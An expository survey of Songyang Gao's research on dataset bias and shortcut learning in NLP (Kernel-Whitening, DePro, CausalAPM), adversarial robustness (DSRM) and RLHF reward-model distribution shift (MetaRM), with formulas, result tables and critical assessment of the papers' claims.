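# Songyang Gao's research on dataset bias and its relation to his work on preference alignment

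## Dataset bias and the tests that reveal it

Songyang Gao is a researcher in natural language processing. His early papers, from the School of Computer Science at Fudan University in Shanghai, examine how a language model can score well on a benchmark without doing the task behind it, and how to change training to prevent this. The fullest of them is *Kernel-Whitening* (2022), by Gao, Dou and colleagues. A bibliographic database entry headed *Songyang Gao* lists at least 42 papers between 2022 and 2025. Many of the later ones are about training chatbots to suit human preferences.

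### One pair of sentences

"The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" describe payments in opposite directions, so neither sentence follows from the other. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that most of the early work uses, nevertheless predicts entailment, meaning that if one sentence is true, the other must be. The pair appears in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), and *CausalAPM* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) uses it as its opening illustration.

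The mistake arises because every word of "The doctor paid the actor" also occurs in the passive sentence, and in BERT's training set, MNLI, that kind of overlap usually goes with entailment. McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI for pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second, and found 2,158 with the label entailment and 261 without it. A model that predicts entailment from this overlap alone is therefore right on 89% of these pairs. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the first sentence only ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can get those right by adding a second crude rule about negation, without giving up the first.

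*Dataset bias* is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the label there but not in the task generally, such as MNLI's count of 2,158 to 261. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between a feature and the label that does not hold outside the training data, in this case between word overlap and entailment. A *shortcut* is the decision rule a model learns from such a link in place of the intended rule, such as answering "entailment" whenever the words match. The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant* (Dou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) treats the first two as synonyms, and *CausalAPM* uses "dataset bias" to mean the model's reliance on the shortcut.

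An ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut, because it is collected in the same way as the training set. Gao and colleagues show in *Kernel-Whitening* that the share of entailments in MNLI rises with word overlap in both the training and test data. Test data that resemble the training data are *in-distribution* (ID), and test data that differ from them in a relevant way are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). A challenge set is an OOD test designed to make one particular shortcut fail.

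### Three tasks and their challenge sets

The early papers use three tasks:

- In natural language inference, a model decides whether a first sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open.
- In fact verification, it decides whether a passage of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or gives too little information.
- In paraphrase identification, it decides whether two sentences mean the same.

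For inference, the training set is MNLI and the challenge set is HANS. McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from thirty templates, with 1,000 pairs each, using only words from the premise in each hypothesis. Half the premises entail their hypotheses, so a model that answers from overlap alone scores 50%. BERT came close to doing this, and was nearly always right when the answer was entailment. Among the non-entailed pairs, its accuracy was 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" (premise) and "The actor saw the doctor" (hypothesis), and 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

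Difficulty alone does not seem to explain BERT's errors on HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of it, well below the 92% that an earlier study found for them on MNLI, but their errors were split evenly between the two answers (75% right on entailments, 77% on the rest), while almost all of BERT's were on one. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, BERT did very well on HANS. So BERT can learn the distinction, but MNLI provides too little training signal for it. However, when the team left passive sentences that entail their hypotheses out of the added data, BERT got 0% of those right, so the improvement was partly superficial.

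In the fact-verification dataset FEVER, the cue is in the claim alone. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a BERT classifier on the claims without the evidence, and it still reached 61.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for always guessing the same label. Annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, often with a negation, so 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims were in claims labelled "refutes". To build FEVER Symmetric, the team wrote a second claim-evidence pair by hand for each original pair, with the same label but a contrary fact, and then also paired each claim with the other's evidence. For example, "Aristotle spent time in Athens" goes with evidence that he joined Plato's Academy there, and "Aristotle did not visit Athens" goes with invented evidence that he never went. Each claim agrees with its own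 evidence and contradicts the other's, so it appears once with each label, and a classifier that uses only the claim can do no better than chance.

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is the training set for paraphrases. In only about 1,000 of its roughly 400,000 pairs, both questions use exactly the same words, and four fifths of those pairs are paraphrases. To supply more pairs with the same words but different meanings, *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) swapped words within sentences, changing "flights from New York to Florida" to "flights from Florida to New York", for example. A language model filtered out clumsy sentences, and human raters judged whether the pairs had the same meaning. BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the Quora part of PAWS. Adding some 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised the PAWS score to 85%.

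The Fudan papers start from these scores for plain BERT, in per cent:

| Training set | BERT, in-distribution | Challenge set | BERT, challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3 | HANS | 61.1 |
| FEVER | 85.4 | FEVER Symmetric, version 1 | 55.2 |
| QQP | 91 | PAWS, non-duplicates | 9.8 |
| QQP | 91 | PAWS, duplicates | 96.9 |

These figures are dated because they describe a model of 110 million parameters. They also make the model look better than it is, since a model that relies only on the cue would still score 50% on HANS and Symmetric. The PAWS rows need to be read together, because a model that labels every pair a duplicate would score 100% on the duplicates and 0% on the non-duplicates.

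Some of the baselines are less certain than they look in a table. The figures 84.3, 61.1 and 9.8 already appear in *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), and Gao and colleagues do not mark the BERT row in *Kernel-Whitening* as their own run. On Symmetric version 1, Utama's team measured 57.9 for plain BERT, while the Fudan papers give 55.2. A claimed gain of just under three points on that set could therefore come entirely from the choice of baseline.

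The problem with the PAWS scores is worse, because the comparison table in *Kernel-Whitening* mixes four rows of F1 scores with accuracies under the heading of accuracy, and those rows cannot be ranked against the others. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, come from a second paper, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), in which plain BERT got an F1 of 17.6 on non-duplicates.

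### The remedies of 2019 to 2021

Most remedies of these years begin with a *bias-only model*, a weak classifier that uses just the suspect features, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, or the claim without its evidence. If it confidently predicts the correct label for a training example, a shortcut can probably solve that example. The simplest method, reweighting, multiplies the example's loss by $1 - p_b$, where $p_b$ is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. An example with $p_b = 0.95$ keeps 5% of its normal weight, and one with $p_b = 0.1$ keeps 90%.

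Schuster and colleagues had reweighted the training data without any such classifier, choosing weights that made phrases less predictive of labels. The weighted share of claims containing "did not" that were labelled "refutes" fell from 83% to 35%. BERT trained with these weights gained 3.3 points on the newly written Symmetric pairs and lost 1.6 on the FEVER development set.

A *product of experts* is an ensemble. It multiplies the probabilities of the main model, $p_d$, and of the bias-only model, now taken over all the labels, and trains on the result:

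$$\mathcal{L} = -\,y \cdot \log \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_d + \log p_b)$$

Suppose there are two labels, and the bias-only model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 while the main model gives it 0.5. Their normalized product is 0.9, so the loss is 0.11, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone. Training on this example therefore changes the main model little. When the bias-only model is wrong, the main model has to outweigh it to reduce the loss, so it learns mostly from those examples. At test time, the main model is used alone. A variant called learned-mixin also learns how much to rely on the bias-only model for each example.

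In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues used the bias-only model for confidence regularisation, which keeps every example at full weight but trains the main model to give less certain answers on examples that a shortcut could solve. Confidence regularisation and the product of experts both raised the HANS score from 61.1 to about 69, but only the product of experts lowered the MNLI test score, by 1.6 points.

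These methods all require someone to know the shortcut in advance. Utama and colleagues removed that requirement in their second paper, reasoning that models learn surface cues first. They planted a cue in MNLI by appending a code for the label to some hypotheses. Early in training, BERT was right on 100% of test pairs with correct codes and almost none with false ones. A copy of the main model trained briefly on a small sample can therefore serve as the bias-only model. Used with a product of experts, it gave 68.5 on HANS, about the same as methods that rely on prior knowledge of the shortcut, but MNLI accuracy dropped from 84.5 to 80.7. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used a much smaller network as the bias-only model and raised BERT from 55.1 to 60.0 on Symmetric.

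### Two objections from Fudan

Dou and colleagues give the Fudan group's clearest argument against these methods, and *Kernel-Whitening* repeats it. The methods need either prior knowledge of the bias or an extra model, with a complicated multi-stage training procedure. They also discard the useful parts of an example along with the cue when they down-weight it. For instance, a pair with high word overlap may still teach a model about negation or tense.

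*End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) had already removed the separate training stage by deriving the bias model from the main model's own shallow layers and training both at once. The comparison in *Kernel-Whitening* omits this method, so the claim that all the alternatives need an extra model holds only for the methods in its table.

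The second objection is stronger, and Utama and colleagues had conceded it in both their papers. How much information a method discards depends on the dataset as well as the method, and the objection is most serious when most examples are biased. They found that overlap features alone solve almost 80% of the QQP training examples, so down-weighting those examples leaves little to learn from. Accuracy on QQP's own duplicates fell from 88.4 to 80.8 with a product of experts, and even confidence regularisation lowered it to 85.0. On MNLI, where the bias-only model is rarely so confident, confidence regularisation did not reduce accuracy.

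The Fudan papers keep the suspect examples and work on features instead. They target the *sentence embedding*, the vector of numbers a model uses to represent a sentence or a pair of sentences. If the part of the vector that carries word overlap could be separated from the part that carries meaning, researchers wouldn't need to decide which examples to distrust.

### Reward models and the preference loss

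Gao's later papers concern a different kind of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. The model then writes two responses to a prompt $x$, and a person chooses one, $y_c$, over the other, $y_r$. From many such comparisons a *reward model* learns to give any response a single number, $r(x, y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired choices, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first, $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimises the pairwise preference loss:

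$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on this gap, not on why people preferred a response, so any feature that tends to separate chosen from rejected responses will lower it, just as word overlap does in MNLI. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the *policy model*, so that its responses get high scores. A penalty on the model's distance from its fine-tuned starting point keeps its responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

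### The papers and Gao's part in them

Every paper below has several authors, and its ideas belong to the whole team.

- February 2022: *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant*, which introduces a method called DePro. Gao is fourth of eight authors.
- December 2022: *Kernel-Whitening*, at the conference EMNLP. Gao is first of four.
- 2023: *CausalAPM*. Gao and Shihan Dou are joint first authors.
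- July 2023: *DSRM*, by Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), at the conference ACL, on robustness to deliberately altered text. Gao is first of eight.
- January 2024: *Secrets of RLHF* Part II. Gao is eleventh of 27.
- May 2024: *MetaRM*, by Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), on reward models whose input drifts during training. Gao is fourth of thirteen.
- 2024: *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, at ACL, on models that refuse harmless requests. Gao is fourth.

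## Removing correlations between features

Word overlap is irrelevant to entailment in general, but in MNLI it tends to occur with relevant features. The Fudan papers of 2022 share the premise that such correlations cause a model to use irrelevant features. On this premise, if training could remove the correlations, the model would not learn to use the irrelevant features, and nobody would need to identify them in advance.

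In *Kernel-Whitening*, Gao and colleagues try to derive this from probabilities. Let $r$ be the relevant features of an example, $i$ the irrelevant ones and $y$ the label. They multiply $P(y \mid r)$ by $P(i \mid r)/P(i)$, which is above 1 when $r$ and $i$ go together, and conclude that the model becomes overconfident. Bayes' rule gives a different factor:

$$P(y \mid r, i) = P(y \mid r)\,\frac{P(i \mid r, y)}{P(i \mid r)}$$

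This factor equals 1 whenever $i$ adds no information about the label once $r$ is known, no matter how strongly $r$ and $i$ are correlated. An ideal model would then ignore $i$. A real model may still use $i$ if $r$ is harder to learn, and Utama and colleagues had found that BERT learns surface cues first. So the premise is reasonable as a claim about training, but it doesn't follow from the derivation.

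### DePro

Covariance, the usual measure of how two features vary together, misses nonlinear dependence. If $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, its covariance with $x^2$ is zero, although $x$ determines $x^2$. DePro, Dou and colleagues' method, therefore passes each feature through *random Fourier features*, functions of the form $\sqrt{2}\cos(\omega x + \phi)$ with $\omega$ and $\phi$ drawn at random. Covariances between these functions detect dependence that covariances between the raw features miss.

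DePro then learns a weight for every training example. The weights are non-negative, average 1, and minimize the squared covariances between features. Each example's loss counts in proportion to its weight. A second component, "purification", ties the sentence embedding more closely to the words that most affect the loss.

On HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, DePro scores 70.3, against 61.1 for plain BERT. It scores 63.2 without decorrelation and 68.7 without purification, so decorrelation accounts for most of the gain. MNLI accuracy falls from 84.3 to 83.2. DePro still reweights examples, which Dou's team criticised in earlier methods, but it takes the weights from covariances rather than from a bias-only model.

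### Kernel-Whitening, step by step

*Whitening* is a linear transformation after which features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The usual version subtracts the mean and multiplies by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The result is *isotropic*, or spread equally in all directions. The idea came from work on sentence similarity without labelled data, where Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, found that whitening consistently improved the embeddings of four language models on seven datasets. BERT-whitening is a linear method of this kind. Gao's team applied it to supervised training and added a kernel to deal with nonlinear dependence. Their method runs as follows:

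1. BERT turns each sentence pair in a batch of 32 into an embedding $z$ of 768 numbers.
2. A *radial basis function (RBF) kernel* compares embeddings by $k(z,z') = \exp(-\gamma\lVert z-z'\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The kernel equals an inner product in a space of very many dimensions, where nonlinear relations between the original features become linear. That space has too many coordinates to compute.
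3. The *Nyström approximation* supplies a short list of coordinates instead. It compares $z$ with a reference set $S$ and computes $\phi(z) = k(z,S)\,G_S^{-1/2}$, where $G_S$ holds the similarities within $S$. Two reference points with similarity 0.6, for example, get the coordinates (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), whose inner product is again 0.6.
4. A batch of 32 is too small a reference set, so the method also stores *global features*, a running average $Z_f \leftarrow \alpha Z_f + (1-\alpha)Z$ of earlier batches $Z$. Together, 32 batch embeddings and 32 global ones give a 64-dimensional $\phi(z)$.
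5. The method chooses a weight for each example in the batch so as to minimise the squared covariances between the new features. This quantity estimates the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), a measure of dependence between variables.
6. The classifier trains on $\phi(z)$, with each example's loss multiplied by its weight.

The Nyström step preserves the similarities, as the 0.6 above illustrates, so it does not whiten anything, despite the method's name. Gao and colleagues mention a further linear normalisation, but neither their equations nor their algorithm listing includes a separate step for it. Without such a step, only the example weights can remove correlations, which makes the method similar to DePro. However, 32 weights cannot in general cancel all 2,016 covariances between pairs of 64 features. The printed formula also allows the useless solution of setting every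 weight to zero, which DePro's constraints exclude.

### The results

The table gives accuracies from *Kernel-Whitening*, in per cent. The numbers 64 and 384 are the dimensions of the transformed embedding. MoCaD is an earlier method that calibrates the confidence of a bias-only model.

| Method | HANS | Symmetric v1 | Symmetric v2 | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
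| Plain BERT | 61.1 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| MoCaD | 70.7 | 65.9 | 69.1 | – | – |
| BERT-whitening, 64 | 69.9 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 82.5 | 34.7 |
| BERT-whitening, 384 | 70.4 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 75.3 | 41.3 |
| Kernel-Whitening, 64 | 70.1 | 65.1 | 69.8 | 91.2 | 32.4 |
| Kernel-Whitening, 384 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 43.2 |

At 384 dimensions, BERT-whitening, which doesn't use a kernel, achieves most of Kernel-Whitening's improvement over BERT: 95% on HANS, 97% on Symmetric version 1 and 72% on version 2. At 64 dimensions, it does better than Kernel-Whitening on Symmetric version 1 and on the PAWS non-duplicates. Kernel-Whitening's lead over MoCaD is 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2 points.

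Gao and colleagues reported averages over four runs without any measure of spread, so it is hard to tell whether such small leads are real. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested a rival method, READ, on the same tasks in *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing*. Over five runs, READ's scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on HANS and 2.1 on Symmetric. READ scored 73.1 on HANS, above Kernel-Whitening, but only 79.6 on MNLI.

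The claim to lead on seven of eight benchmarks holds only if the comparison excludes plain BERT and uses the better of the 64- and 384-dimension versions on each benchmark. With BERT included, the number is five, and the 384-dimension version alone leads on four.

Even on the generous count, Kernel-Whitening does not have the best result on PAWS. The table in *Kernel-Whitening* lists 69.4 on non-duplicates for a product of experts and 43.2 for Kernel-Whitening, but the table mixes F1 scores with accuracies, and the 69.4 is an F1 score. Learned-mixin's accuracy of 51.7 is still higher than Kernel-Whitening's. Kernel-Whitening's gain on non-duplicates comes with a fall on duplicates, from 96.9 to 72.7. Wang, Huang and colleagues combined both halves into a single F1 score and got 45.2 for Kernel-Whitening and 44.0 for plain BERT.

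Gao and colleagues' method takes 38% longer per training epoch than ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI and 34% longer on FEVER. They describe this as nearly the same as fine-tuning and say the method adds a sixth as much time as MoCaD does, but by their own figures it adds about a quarter as much.

Gao and his colleagues also measured covariance between features over 50,000 training steps and found that it fell most with Kernel-Whitening. The method therefore reduces correlation, but it is less clear whether this is why accuracy improves, because no ablation separates the effect of the transformation from that of the example weights.

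### A test with two features

Suppose a core feature $c$ always equals the label, and a surface feature $s$ agrees with it in 90% of the training examples. Both take the values +1 and −1 equally often, so each has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Symmetric whitening, which keeps the new coordinates as close as possible to the old ones, gives

$$c' = 1.491\,c - 0.745\,s, \qquad s' = -0.745\,c + 1.491\,s.$$

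These two coordinates are uncorrelated with each other, but $s'$, the one nearest the surface feature, still has a correlation of 0.447 with the label because it now contains some of $c$. *Kernel-Whitening* overlooks this mixing and treats the transformed features as if one group still held only relevant information and the other only irrelevant.

The least-squares predictor doesn't change either. In the new coordinates it is $0.894\,c' + 0.447\,s'$, which equals $c$, as before. Any linear predictor on the whitened features is also a linear predictor on the original ones, and vice versa.

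In this example, the predictor was already right. The model might instead detect $c$ imperfectly, through a feature $\tilde{c}$ that matches the label 90% of the time and errs independently of $s$. Least squares then gives $\tilde{c}$ and $s$ the same weight, 0.488, so the model relies on the shortcut. Whitening doesn't change this predictor either.

Reweighting does better in the original example. The two combinations in which $c$ and $s$ agree each make up 45% of the data, and the two in which they disagree each make up 5%. Weights of 0.556 and 5, respectively, give all four equal shares, and $s$ is then uncorrelated with $c$ and the label. These weights reduce the influence of exactly the examples that a model can solve with a shortcut, much as the older methods do.

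Even this works only because $c$ equals the label. If the weights balance the imperfect $\tilde{c}$ against $s$, the correlation between $s$ and the label falls only from 0.8 to 0.488, and the best predictor still gives both features equal weight. Balancing $s$ against the label would remove this correlation, but that requires knowing what $s$ is.

### What whitening might still change

The example assumes a linear classifier trained to its optimum on fixed features. BERT's features change during training, and training stops after a few epochs, so whitening could still help.

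Removing correlations can change the order in which a model learns features. When gradient descent starts from zero weights on the raw features, the first step changes the weights on $c$ and $s$ in the ratio 1 to 0.8. On whitened features, the model depends only on $c$ after the first step, so it relies less on the surface feature if training stops early. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a similar effect in a simple probe for true and false statements. The probe uses the direction between the two class averages, and whitening changes its predictions because the probe does not otherwise correct for covariance.

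Whitening also helps under regularisation, which penalises large weights. With a penalty of 0.2 times the sum of squared weights, least squares on the raw features gives $c$ a weight of 0.7 and $s$ a weight of 0.2. On whitened features, the same penalty gives $0.833\,c$, with no reliance on $s$. Neither benefit appears with the imperfect $\tilde{c}$, where the best predictor uses $s$.

Reducing the number of dimensions can also discard useful information. If a method keeps only the direction of greatest variance in the raw features, it keeps $c + s$, which is zero whenever the two disagree, so it loses the examples that could teach a model to tell them apart. Whitening afterwards cannot recover the discarded directions. *Frozen Cores Need Task Signal* (2026) gives experimental evidence that this order matters when adapting a language model with little data. Whitening before reducing dimensions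 improved accuracy by 2.7 to 17.2 points over no whitening, with some of the largest gains on RTE, an inference task.

### Later tests of whitening and isotropy

The broadest negative evidence comes from Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu's *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024). They trained simple classifiers on fixed embeddings from eight models, using seven datasets and five kinds of whitening. Whitening lowered average accuracy from 79.5 to 76.3 for BERT and from 81.4 to 66.4 for LLaMA2. They report a loss "without exception", though accuracy rose by 0.1 points for one of the 56 pairs of model and dataset, AnglE-BERT on a dataset of question types.

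These losses tend to grow with the embedding's dimension. LLaMA, with 4,096 dimensions, dropped from 90.4 to 60.8 on a dataset of only 3,777 examples. Overfitting would explain this, since whitening scales up directions with little variance, which may be mostly noise. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) had already reported that whitening can reduce or prevent generalisation. The risk should be smaller for Kernel-Whitening, which uses 64 or 384 dimensions and about 392,000 MNLI training pairs.

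Isotropy also conflicts with classification more generally. A classifier works best when examples with the same label form a tight cluster. For three labels, perfectly tight clusters are three points, which span at most two dimensions, whereas an isotropic embedding spreads equally over all 64 or 384. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue mathematically that isotropy is incompatible with tight clusters. They also optimised embeddings for four classification tasks, and in all four, isotropy decreased as the clusters became clearer. However, they looked only at the data used for the optimisation, and they concede that enforcing isotropy might be a reasonable regulariser because it stops a representation from fitting one set of labels too closely.

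Experiments with fine-tuning mostly agree. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, found that making an already fine-tuned embedding more isotropic lowered performance, probably because fine-tuning concentrates task information in a few dominant directions. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, got better results on many tasks by making embeddings less isotropic during fine-tuning. However, *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022) proposes isotropy as a regulariser for an earlier stage, supervised pre-training. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes that the best degree of isotropy depends on the task, and that similarity and retrieval generally benefit from more.

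None of these studies directly refutes Kernel-Whitening, because they measure accuracy on ordinary test data, where removing a shortcut can itself lower the score. The best evidence that whitening can reduce bias comes from research on images. In *Controllable Feature Whitening for Hyperparameter-Free Bias Mitigation*, Cho, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained one network to recognise the target and another to recognise the bias, such as the background behind a bird. They whitened both sets of features together and gave the final classifier only the whitened target features. This method outperformed earlier ones on four datasets.

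Cho's team had labels for the bias, which gave them two advantages over Gao's. They knew which half to discard, whereas Kernel-Whitening gives its classifier every coordinate, and they could compute the covariance as if all combinations of target and bias were equally common, like the equal shares in the two-feature example. Using only this balanced covariance led to overfitting, because reweighting a few rare images does not make them more varied. They therefore blended it with the ordinary covariance.

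For text, *UNMASK* (2026) compares several remedies on HANS. A product of experts with example weighting raised BERT's score by 12.6 points to 65.0 (standard deviation 4.4). LEACE, which uses a linear operation to erase a chosen concept from the embedding, lowered the MNLI score by about 15 points and was ineffective against the bias. RoBERTa, a newer model, reached 74.5 without debiasing, more than any of the Fudan methods achieved with BERT. In *FairFlow*, Cheng and Amiri (2025) had already cautioned that results obtained mostly on BERT might not carry over to other models.

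Few outside researchers have run Kernel-Whitening. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) included it in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, a study of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. They found it to be one of two methods "particularly sensitive" to model size and random seed, which is another reason not to rely on leads of a few tenths of a point.

### CausalAPM: a separate place for word overlap

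*CausalAPM* (2023) separates word overlap from meaning instead of trying to decorrelate everything. It compresses BERT's embedding to 64 numbers, 4 for word overlap and 60 for meaning. A small network learns to predict the overlap between the two sentences from the 4 numbers. A second network tries to predict the 4 from the 60, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail, to keep information about overlap out of the 60. The final answer combines predictions from both parts but gives the overlap part a weight of only 0.15.

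The method's designers choose the suspect feature beforehand, although the paper's comparison table lists the method as needing no prior knowledge of the bias. The training target is the number of shared words divided by the length of the longer sentence. The reason for this choice appears in their preliminary experiment, where a β-VAE, a network that separates factors without being told which ones to look for, reached only 65.6 on HANS. They concluded that an autoencoder cannot guarantee representations that generalise well without prior knowledge.

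CausalAPM scores 71.1 on HANS and 84.2 on MNLI. On PAWS, it scores 31.3 on non-duplicates and 79.1 on duplicates. The 64-dimension version of Kernel-Whitening, which the comparison omits, does better on both, scoring 32.4 and 91.2. When the team removed the overlap part from the final prediction, accuracy stayed well above BERT's on the challenge sets but fell markedly on in-distribution data, as expected if overlap helps on ordinary test data.

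CausalAPM's improvement on FEVER Symmetric is harder to explain. That test set is designed to control for cues in the claim alone, whereas CausalAPM's target measures overlap between claim and evidence. Gao's team did find a mild link between that overlap and BERT's answers on fact verification, but CausalAPM's gain on version 1 of FEVER Symmetric, from 55.2 to 66.1, is larger than its 10-point gain on HANS, where word overlap is the cue.

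## Distribution shift, from adversarial training to reward models

Word overlap stops predicting entailment when the test data change. This is one kind of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Gao's papers from 2023 onwards deal with two other kinds. DSRM addresses text that someone has edited to mislead a classifier, and MetaRM addresses the shift that RLHF itself causes by changing the responses that the reward model scores.

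### DSRM: reweighting instead of editing

Adversarial training makes a classifier robust by training it on the worst small change to each input:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ are the model's parameters, $\delta$ is the change to the input's embedding, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. Finding $\delta$ takes several gradient steps per example. FreeLB++, a strong method of this kind, takes ten times as long per epoch as ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

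Gao and colleagues instead measure how far such changes move the dataset as a whole, using the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that examples from one distribution must move to form the other. If no example moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the average distance is at most $\varepsilon$, so the distribution of altered examples lies within $\varepsilon$ of the clean one. The worst expected loss over all distributions within that distance is therefore at least as large as the adversarial loss. Training a model to lower this upper bound should make it robust without the need to generate altered text.

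The algorithm works on one batch at a time:

1. A copy of the model takes an ordinary training step, with equal weight on every example.
2. The method computes the copy's loss on a separate batch from a validation set.
3. It differentiates this loss with respect to the example weights and moves each weight in the direction that increases the loss.
4. The real model trains on the first batch with the new weights.

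The bound does not cover this algorithm, because reweighting cannot produce an altered sentence. Suppose every clean example has a loss of 0.1, but a small edit to any example raises its loss to 2. The adversarial loss is then 2, while every weighted average of the clean losses is 0.1. Gao and colleagues also treat all pairs of examples as equally far apart, so $\varepsilon$ no longer measures the size of a change to the text. They present this as a convenience and rely on the experiments to justify it.

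The derivative in step 3 shows which examples gain weight. For example $i$ it is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial w_i} = -\,a\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla L_i,$$

where $a$ is the size of the trial step. An example gains weight if training on it would increase the validation loss. This differs from having a high loss, which is how Gao and colleagues describe the examples their objective emphasises. On MNLI, the rule would probably favour the exceptions to the overlap shortcut, since they pull against the majority, but mislabelled examples do that too. The team tested neither case. DePro also reweights clean examples, but it takes the weights from covariances between features.

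The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on unaltered text and under TextFooler, an attack that replaces the words most important to a prediction.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned, attacked | Best rival, attacked | DSRM, attacked | Fine-tuned, clean | DSRM, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5.7 | 28.4 | 32.8 | 93.1 | 91.5 |
| QNLI | 5.8 | 25.6 | 27.6 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
| IMDB | 10.3 | 49.6 | 56.3 | 92.1 | 93.4 |
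| AG News | 28.6 | 51.5 | 62.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |

DSRM has the highest accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. It also trains faster than the competing adversarial methods. An epoch on SST-2 takes 607 seconds, compared with 227 for fine-tuning and 2,278 for FreeLB++. Small values of $\varepsilon$, up to about 0.2, improve accuracy both on clean data and under attack. Larger values make the model more robust but lower its accuracy on clean data.

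Ordinary regularisation may partly explain these gains, since the bound does not. Plain BERT overfits after one epoch on SST-2 and IMDB, while DSRM's training and test losses stay closer together. Flooding-X, the best competing method on SST-2 and QNLI, restricts the training loss and, like DSRM, uses no adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues do not report a run with random example weights, which would show how much the choice of weights matters.

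### Reward scores that bunch together

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses from an early version of the policy model, and then has to score responses from later versions. In MetaRM, Dou and colleagues took 1,000 prompts, sampled two responses to each at successive points in reinforcement learning, and measured the gap between the two responses' scores. They found that the variance of these gaps fell as training went on, and concluded that the reward model gradually loses its ability to tell responses apart.

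The responses may also have become more alike, in which case smaller gaps would be correct. The team's measure of similarity between responses to harmlessness prompts rises from 0.07 for the supervised model, the starting point of RLHF, to 0.47 after reinforcement learning. But it covers the whole test set, not just responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't settle the question.

MetaRM first appeared as a section of *Secrets of RLHF* Part II, by Wang and colleagues, and then as a separate preprint. The AAAI conference published it in April 2025 as *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*. The published version has the same method, algorithm and main results as the preprint, and adds the similarity measure and a test of different trial-step sizes.

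### How MetaRM works

One remedy for the shift is to collect new human comparisons after each round of training, which is slow and expensive. MetaRM uses the original comparisons together with unlabelled responses from the current policy. For $k$ responses to the same prompt (five in the experiments), it measures how far apart their scores $r_i$ are:

$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_i - r_j|\big)$$

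Each training step then has three parts:

1. From the current parameters $\theta$, the reward model takes a trial step that increases $J$ on the new responses, giving $\theta' = \theta + \eta\nabla J(\theta)$.
2. At $\theta'$, the method computes the gradient of the usual preference loss on a batch of human-labelled pairs.
3. It applies that gradient to the original parameters, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\nabla L(\theta')$, and discards the trial step.

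This is a form of *meta-learning*, in which the effect of one training step guides another.

$J$ increases with the spread of the scores, regardless of which response is better. With two responses it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(|r_1 - r_2|)$, so widening the gap from 0.2 to 2 raises it from 0.275 to 0.440, even if the worse response has the higher score.

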